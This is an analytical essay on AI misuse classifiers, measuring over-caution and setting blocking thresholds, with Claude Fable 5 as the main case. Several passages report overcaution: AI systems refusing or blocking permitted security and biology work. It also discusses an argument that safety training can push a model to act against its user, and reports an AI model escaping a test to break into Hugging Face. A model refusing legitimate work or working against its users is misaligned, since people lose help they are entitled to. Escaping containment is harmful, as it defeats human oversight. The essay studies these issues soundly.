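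The share of sessions with at least one fallback can be much higher than the share of requests that fall back. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, a session rate of 5% would mean that about 0.26% of requests fell back. Real fallbacks tend to come in clusters, so the rate per request could be quite different.

An average fallback rate also doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose 4% of users ask only about biology and fall back in every session, while the other 96% never do. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the average is 4%, which sounds small, but the users who ask about biology get no benefit from the new model.

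Two much smaller figures measure other things. One is the original system card's estimate of about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, quotes this estimate, which refers only to the hidden safeguard on AI development that Anthropic withdrew within two days.

The other figure, a refusal rate of 0.05% of queries, predates Fable 5. It comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 Anthropic paper about an improved version of the classifiers on earlier models. It isn't comparable with the 5% figure because those classifiers covered fewer subjects and the rate is a share of queries rather than sessions.

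Those earlier classifiers also illustrate a practical way to estimate false positives without labeling every request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Hardly any ordinary traffic comes from people building weapons, so nearly all the additional refusals were probably false positives.

The same reasoning suggests that most of the Fable 5 sessions with a fallback were harmless. Figures like these can show the rough scale of the blocking and whether it is rising or falling, but they don't give the share of harmless *cybersecurity* requests that the classifiers block, which a security team would want to know before relying on the model.

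### Reports of blocked work

User complaints can provide some of the details that averages omit. In November 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. The tool found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work, according to techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026).

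Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, so this block was an error by the company's standard. Another, less clear-cut complaint concerned the developer's question about whether public attack code could be adapted to work against the product. Defenders have good reasons to ask this, but it comes close to exploit development, which Anthropic intends to block for everyone it hasn't vetted.

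The developer finally turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and used it to confirm the flaw, help correct it and check the result. The safeguard delayed the work but didn't prevent it, and it led the developer, a customer, to use a model with fewer restrictions.

David Bianco, of Cisco's Talos security research group, calls this kind of loss a "safety penalty". In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that it is most serious during an attack, when an analyst whose model refuses to help has to do the work by hand. His main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI model that escaped from a test in July 2026. Hugging Face's usual cloud-based model refused to help investigate, and switching to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response.

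Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting such models is its business, and Bianco points out that most organisations lack that expertise. The example shows how damaging a refusal can be in an emergency. But Bianco doesn't identify the model that refused, so the example isn't evidence about Fable 5's classifiers.

Bianco also argues that attackers face no such penalty, since they can pick a model that doesn't refuse them, and that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If the gap is also small in cybersecurity, Fable 5's classifiers keep little from attackers who are willing to switch. Defenders who prepare in advance could switch too, so the penalty for them would be mostly delay. If Fable 5 is still well ahead, as Anthropic maintains, the classifiers protect more, but blocked defenders also lose more. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how far open-weight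 models lag behind on particular kinds of attack, which could be tested.

One credible complaint shows that some over-caution occurs, and it can describe harm that a trigger rate doesn't measure, such as hours lost during an attack. But complaints are a poor guide to how often over-caution occurs, because people whose requests went through have no reason to write about it. Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse. If several teams published these records along with the kinds of task involved, readers could see the rate for cybersecurity work, which the company's averages leave out.

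### Harmful requests that still get through

Strict safeguards can also let harmful requests through. The US Government Accountability Office ran covert tests in which four of the most used chatbots still gave feasible help with serious attacks, according to its report *Artificial Intelligence*. The tests took place in spring 2026, before Fable 5's release, so they don't show whether its larger margin would have stopped the same requests.

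Anthropic also looks for misuse that its safeguards missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation after it responds. On Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

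Even a false-positive rate of 1% produces many false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a million are potentially harmful. The method flags 780 of them, along with about 9,990 harmless ones, so about 93% of its alarms are false. A classifier that blocked conversations with the same error rates would block almost 13 harmless ones for each harmful one. The method assesses a conversation only after the model has answered, so a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but the user still gets the answer. This also means that harmful answers reach the user before the method can flag them.

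Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This doesn't necessarily mean that the biology or cybersecurity classifiers failed to block harmful requests, because misuse includes anything that might break Anthropic's usage policy. The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it can't be used to detect kinds of harm that both overlook.

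### Whether strict safeguards can cause misaligned behaviour

Most critics of over-caution object to the help that people lose. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (November 2026) argues that safeguards against misuse can also make the model itself more dangerous. It is hard to make a model resist people who try repeatedly and skillfully to get forbidden help, and simeon_c argues that training that succeeds has to create an aversion far stronger than any person's. simeon_c thinks this aversion then spreads to everything near the forbidden subject, where the model becomes suspicious of its user and may act against that user's wishes.

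The argument arose from one incident in which, by simeon_c's account, an AI system in effect refused to obey simeon_c's co-founder. simeon_c compares the cause to trauma, but the argument requires only that training generalises too broadly. Good evidence supports part of that claim. Lu and colleagues found that training a model to refuse harmful requests also taught it to refuse harmless ones that resembled them.

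Working against a user is a much larger step than refusing a harmless request, and a single incident can't establish that one leads to the other. The post also notes that recent incidents have been concentrated in cybersecurity. Safeguards could be the reason, but developers also test their models' cybersecurity skills intensively and give them powerful tools for those tests, which creates more opportunities for something to go wrong.

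simeon_c proposes to test the idea with a series of prompts that run from clearly unrelated to cybersecurity to closely related, and predicts that misaligned behaviour will rise steeply along the way. A rise would not be enough by itself, since harder or more adversarial tasks might produce one too. The experiment would also need models with weaker safeguards for comparison, which simeon_c suggests as well.

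Fable and Mythos would be useful for part of this comparison because they share an underlying model. Any refusals trained into that model are the same in both, so differences in behaviour would have to come from the classifiers around it. Anthropic assumed at launch that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because of the shared model. simeon_c suspects, with low confidence, that external filters can also do harm, because a filter that fires may end an agent's run and so give the agent a reason to avoid triggering it. A model could only respond to this if it could learn that the filter was there.

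simeon_c's current best guess is that developers should remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including the filters, and help companies to strengthen their defences. For biology, the post recommends keeping the classifiers but removing the refusals trained into the model. It also proposes a rule for deciding about cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic would each estimate what share of recent critical attacks used its models, then double the result to approximate the share for all closed models. If the total exceeded half, developers should remove the safeguards built into the models.

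That rule is flawed because it uses the share of attacks that involved a closed model, which shows how often the safeguards failed but not how many attacks they prevented. Suppose that 60 of 100 recent attacks used closed models, and that the safeguards had stopped another 540. Following the rule would mean removing the safeguards, and attacks could rise from 100 to 640.

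## Measuring the cost of a stricter proxy and judging whether it is worth paying

To judge a safeguard, a developer has to estimate both the harm it prevents and the harmless use it blocks. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones would stop 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

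Both error rates are only 1%, yet the classifier blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. This is because only 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, a share called the *base rate*. If the base rate were 1 in 100, the same classifier would block one harmless request for each harmful one.

### Requests, sessions and users

Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 users, who each have five sessions of 20 requests. The 100,000 wrong blocks might hit every user once, or they might all hit 1,000 users who work in a field that the classifier blocks completely.

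| Measure | One block per user | All blocks on 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests wrongly blocked | 1% | 1% |
| Sessions with a wrong block | 20% | 1% |
| Users with a wrong block | 100% | 1% |
| Share of an affected user's requests blocked | 1% | 100% |

The second pattern looks much better if the developer counts sessions or users, but it leaves 1,000 people unable to use the model at all. A single average, such as Fable 5's trigger rate per session, doesn't show which pattern occurred.

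Soon after Fable 5's launch, an anonymous tester found that its safeguards blocked harmless exam questions far more often in some subjects than in others. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that they blocked 43 of 120 questions (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The overall rate mostly reflects the tester's choice of subjects. The rates for single subjects are also rough, because a classifier that blocks 18% of a subject's questions would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none in a sample of 15.

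How often a classifier wrongly blocks questions depends on their difficulty as well as their subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a broad academic test, but 26% of those in a test written for experts. Wrongful blocking may therefore most affect the people who could do the most with a strong model.

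### Why blocked requests hide their outcome

A classifier wrongly blocking a harmless request can be harder to detect than a model answering a harmful one, because the block leaves no answer to judge and no result to follow up, while damage from a harmful answer may eventually come to light.

Missing outcomes can also distort tests. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how well language models screened 200 test sequences, 100 of them stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to screen 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Its error rates therefore cover only the other 111, which may have been the easier cases.

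A developer can recover some of the missing information by having experts label a random sample of blocked requests. In the example with 10 million requests, a sample of 1,000 blocked ones would contain about one harmful request, which is enough to show that nearly all the blocks are over-caution. But random sampling would almost certainly miss the leak, which is one harmful request among 9.9 million allowed ones. To estimate leaks, the developer has to attack the classifier, as researchers do to find the upper end of the bracket for image classifiers.

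If some kinds of request are rare, experts can label a fixed number of each kind and weight the results by how common each kind is. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used this method to estimate what share of the security rules people write for a coding agent have a matching built-in control. The estimate from an automatic classifier was 16.6%, but it fell to 4.4% after people labelled 180 sampled passages, 60 from each of three groups. Most of the difference came from how strictly the labellers defined a match, so experts who label blocked requests also need a precise definition of "harmless".

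The developer has to keep the requests long enough for someone to read them. Anthropic stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Even then, the text may not show who sent a request or why.

*Shadow running* means applying a rule to live traffic and recording its results without acting on them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI agent's monitor, which included a rule against repeated boilerplate text. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule fired on a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor raised no alarms for the next 26 days. If they had enforced the rule immediately, the false alarm would have recurred daily. But the lack of alarms doesn't show that the monitor would catch real fabrications.

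To estimate the over-caution of a strict rule already in force, a developer can run a looser rule alongside it in shadow mode. If the strict rule blocks 100,000 requests and the looser one would block only 15,000 of them, experts can review a sample of the other 85,000. The review won't show what users would have done with the answers. For low-stakes subjects, the developer could let a random 1% of the disputed requests through and watch what happens, but this would be reckless if a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

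When blocked requests go to a weaker model, the loss is the difference in quality between the two models' answers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every blocked question counted as a failure. The fallback therefore added almost 38 points, and a perfect score without safeguards would have been only about 7 points higher.

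The loss may be larger on long tasks. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. But the second group of tasks may have been harder. Anthropic could make a fairer comparison by privately giving the same blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and asking graders to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

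### When a few lost uses carry most of the value

A count of blocked requests gives a homework question the same weight as a request that would help develop a new drug. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 requests, of which 990 are worth 1 point each and 10 are worth 1,000 points each. The total loss is 10,990 points. If the developer stops blocking 850 of the 1-point requests, the number of wrong blocks falls by 85%, but the loss falls by less than 8%.

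Anthropic's August update may have had a similar effect. It cut biology fallbacks by about 85% but kept the block on professional drug research, which may be where the strongest model helps most. Anthropic says Mythos 5 helped its protein experts speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates.

Averages over benchmarks can hide the same kind of loss. When the testing company Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's overall index score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, although its GPQA score fell sharply. Hubinger's performance competitiveness condition avoids this mistake by comparing the best accepted option with the best safe one, but it doesn't count small losses that affect many people.

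### The threshold for blocking

Once a developer has estimates of the harm and the loss, the decision for a single request takes only a few lines of algebra. Let p be the chance that the request is harmful, H the cost of the harm if the model answers, and B the benefit lost if the classifier blocks a harmless request. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is better when

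p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B/(B + H).

If H is 100,000 times B, the threshold is 1/100,001, so the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm. That includes a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, even though it is 99.99% likely to be harmless.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a general version of this threshold and applies it to credit card payments. In one example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 3.8%. A developer could similarly set a different threshold for each subject.

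Doctors use the rule in reverse to infer how a patient weighs two errors from the risk at which he would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Similarly, an AI company that blocks requests with a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm is acting as if H were about 100,000 times B.

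In the medical literature, *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* also gives a test for a whole classifier, which should do better than both treating everyone and treating no one. The table applies this test to the 10 million requests, with net value in units of B.

| Policy | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Net value if H = 100,000 B | Net value if H = 1,000 B |
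|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the classifier | 99 | 99,999 | +9.8 million | −999 |
| Block everything | 100 | 9,999,900 | +100 | −9.9 million |

At the higher value of H, the classifier is far better than either extreme, although 99.9% of its blocks are wrong. At the lower value, it does slightly more harm than good.

Some safeguards fail the test at any value of H. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) evaluated a prompt that primed a model to refuse. The prompt stopped none of the harmful requests, yet the model refused 39% of the harmless ones, compared with 8% without any safeguard.

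### What a fallback changes

A good fallback lowers B, which justifies a stricter rule. Suppose again that a harmless answer is worth 10 points from Fable 5 and 8 from Opus 4.8, and that H is 1 million points. If a blocked request is refused, B is 10 and the threshold is about 1 in 100,000. If Opus 4.8 answers it instead, B is 2 and the threshold drops to about 1 in 500,000.

This assumes that the fallback gives an attacker no help. If an attacker could do half as much damage with Opus 4.8 as with Fable 5, the fallback prevents only half of H, and the threshold becomes 1 in 250,000. The best fallback is therefore nearly as good as the main model on harmless requests and much worse on harmful ones. Such a fallback may not be possible in a field like virus design, where both kinds of request need the same skill.

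### Errors in the estimates

When p is small, the rule is almost the same as blocking if p × H exceeds B. Overestimating either p or H by a factor of ten therefore makes the threshold ten times too strict.

Mistakes about p are easy to make because developers train classifiers on far more harmful examples than real traffic contains. Elkan shows how to correct for this. In terms of odds, meaning the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm,

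real odds = classifier's odds × (odds in real traffic / odds in the training data).

Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 real requests. A real request that scores 99% then has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and one that scores 50% has about a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is the threshold for a refusal in the example above. If only 1 in a million real requests were harmful, the developer should raise the cutoff from 50% to about 91%. The same correction would be right if 1 in 100,000 were still harmful but H were a tenth as large.

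Elkan's formula assumes that harmful requests look the same in real use as in training. Attackers try to break that assumption by disguising their requests. A safety margin is meant to compensate for the resulting errors in p.

### Harm that is possible anyway

One objection is that a block prevents nothing if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The rule can account for this by counting only the additional harm as H. For example, Anthropic treats finding a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models can find it too.

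Counting only additional harm can mislead when several companies do it at once. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models, and each concludes that its own safeguards are useless because attackers could switch to the other's model. If both then remove their safeguards, attackers gain a capability they would have lacked had both kept them. The calculation is sounder when the alternative is an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it.

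A related objection is that safeguards push people towards unguarded models. Bianco reports that state-backed groups that AI companies had banned began running models on their own computers. If 90% of attackers would switch to an equally capable model, a block prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the threshold for blocking should be about ten times higher.

But harmless users can switch to other models too, which lowers B. If switching were free and the other models were just as good, a block would prevent almost no misuse and deprive harmless users of almost nothing. Its main effect would be to stop the developer from watching for misuse by users who left.

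### Defenders who lose help

B can include serious harm, because some people need the blocked answer to prevent an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after the company's July break-in, safeguards on commercial models blocked the investigation because the requests contained real attack commands. The team used an open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

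*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured such refusals with 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. The models are old, and the researchers' software also counted vague answers as refusals, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The results still show that an average can mislead, since refusals were most common on some of the most urgent tasks.

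Including the defenders' losses in B fixes this. Suppose a blocked answer is worth 10 points in ordinary use, and one block in 1,000 leads to a break-in that causes a loss of 100,000 points. The average loss per block is then 110 points, and with H at 1 million points, the threshold rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000.

In some systems, inaction is the main danger. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested AI agents that could send public alerts and dispatch emergency services. In one condition, the researchers told the agents not to act when in doubt.

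| Model | Genuine emergencies missed | Successful attacks | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% → 65.0% | 2.7% → 1.8% | 0.85 → 1.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% → 100% | 3.7% → 0% | 1.00 → 1.80 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 1.00 → 1.60 |

The extra caution prevented few attacks because few had succeeded without it. The researchers prove that a more cautious policy increases total harm whenever the emergencies it newly misses do more harm than the attacks it prevents would have done. This is the blocking rule added up over many cases. But judging from the percentages, the two larger models each faced only eight or nine genuine emergencies. The harm scores also depend on how much harm the researchers chose to assign to each outcome.

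Hugging Face says explicitly that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to prepare a capable model of their own before an attack.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

If H is large enough, the rule seems to justify any ban. With H at 10 trillion points and B at 10, it blocks any request with more than a 1 in a trillion chance of causing the catastrophe. Nobody can show that even a question about baking falls below that threshold. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar problem, since it avoids every new action that any of its theories links to disaster.

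One way to estimate the risk per request is to estimate the total risk and divide it by the number of requests. Suppose a model receives 1 billion biology requests a year, and experts think that answering all of them would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that does 10 trillion points of harm. The expected harm is 1 billion points a year, or 1 point per request. If a fallback loses 2 points of value per request, sending every request to it loses about twice as much value as the harm it prevents.

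A classifier could do much better if it can pick out the 1% of requests that carry 99% of the risk. Blocking those requests prevents 990 million points of expected harm and loses only about 20 million. So even extreme stakes may justify a narrow block without justifying a ban on the whole subject.

This reply depends on an estimate of the added risk, which nobody can check well. If the added risk were 1 in 10, the 1% of risk left after the narrow block would still average about 10 points per request, and the rule would block everything. Critics and supporters of a broad ban may agree on the rule but disagree about the total risk. Anthropic supports its view with capability tests that showed Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor, and with a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that the danger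 is more than a bare possibility, but it doesn't establish how probable the danger is.

The calculation should also include vast benefits, even if they are unlikely. Research that a classifier blocks might have a small chance of leading to a vaccine that stops a pandemic. A developer who counts the remote catastrophes a ban might prevent, but not the remote benefits it might block, will always favour the ban.

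### Blocking broadly to release sooner

Anthropic also defends its launch rules by saying that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Suppose the model receives 1 million requests a day, 5% of them about biology, and each of its answers is worth 2 points more than one from the older model. Releasing it 60 days earlier with all biology requests blocked would gain other users 114 million points and leave biology users no worse off than a delay would.

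The argument doesn't show that a broad block was better than a somewhat narrower one at launch, and it supports the block less as time passes. Once a precise classifier is ready, biology users in this example lose 100,000 points for each further day the broad block stays in place. An early release also brings forward any harm from requests that the safeguards miss, and the 114 million points don't include that harm.

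### Ways to lose less

Developers have several ways to reduce over-caution without accepting more harm. Each one affects a different part of the blocking rule.

| Method | What it changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finer checks | gives a better estimate of p for each request | can't separate people who send the same words |
| Verified users | lowers p for people the developer has vetted | excludes people without approval, and accounts can be stolen |
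| Handing over to a human | replaces a guess with a person's judgment | reviewers' time |
| Scheduled loosening | updates p, H and B as evidence arrives | nobody can take back a harmful answer |

A second, more thorough classifier can review whatever a quick first one flags. If it reversed 99% of the 100,000 wrong blocks in the opening example and upheld 99% of the correct ones, about 1,000 wrong blocks would remain and the system would still stop 98 harmful requests.

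Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested such a system in shadow mode on a month of real traffic. The first stage flagged about 5.5% of the traffic, but the whole system would have refused only 0.05%. Attackers hired to test it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than for earlier versions. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears, because the paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for a 2025 system but also lists 0.073% for its own version of that generation.

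Gains from a second check can be modest. *SIRF* (2026) describes a content-control system in which a second model released 20% of the first model's false positives. An extra stage may also do no better than adjusting the settings of a simpler system. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares two systems set to refuse 4.0% of harmless test prompts. The simpler one let through 4.6% of unsafe prompts, and the one with an extra review of answers let through 5.6%.

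A check can also be narrower if it is kept secret. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that it had hidden Fable 5's safeguard on AI development because attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be more robust. A hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic later called this the wrong tradeoff because users should know which safeguards apply to them.

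If requests from vetted users are 100 times less likely to be harmful than requests from strangers, a request that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful when a stranger sends it has about a 1 in 100,000 chance when a vetted user does. Vetting has to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can type a claim to be authorised. In Campbell and colleagues' study, such claims made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that contained one, and 13.7% after the researchers removed the claims.

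OpenAI has a programme similar to Anthropic's, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Its classifiers block fewer requests from defenders OpenAI has vetted. Identifying users also limits the damage from a false alarm. If a business gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user whose traffic looks suspicious, after a human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation.

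Suppose a human reviewer always decides correctly and each review loses 5 points, with B at 10 and H at 1 million. Review then loses the fewest points on average when p is between about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2. The developer should allow the request below that range and block it above. If a good fallback lowers B to 2, review is never the best choice, because blocking loses at most 2 points.

Human review quickly becomes unmanageable for a public chatbot. At two minutes each, reviewing the 100,000 wrongly blocked requests in the opening example would take more than 3,300 hours. Asking a person, like asking a mentor, works better for agents that rarely take important actions.

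Yusuf and colleagues tested this with a gate that sent an important action to a human only if the text the agent had read matched a known attack pattern. The gate came with instructions that marked outside text as untrusted. The harm scores were 0.66 for Haiku, 1.00 for Sonnet and 0.60 for GPT-5, each at least as good as the score without a defence. Agents missed no more emergencies than before. One attack succeeded because its wording matched no known pattern. The scores don't account for the human's time, so they somewhat overstate the gate's benefit.

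*Scheduled loosening.* A strict rule that made sense at launch can become too strict as other models catch up and H falls. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it hoped to narrow the biology block as soon as possible. It did so about two months later, but had not named a date or test in advance. Developers could instead set a review date and say what evidence would lead them to relax the rule, such as expert labels showing that a looser rule, run in shadow mode, would let through almost no harmful requests.

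Loosening the rule automatically on a fixed date would be riskier, because new evidence can also show that more caution is needed. Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity classifier less than a month after launch. If loosening a rule was a mistake, the developer can restore the old one but can't take back dangerous instructions that people have already received. The case for loosening in small steps is therefore strongest where a single leak could do the most damage.
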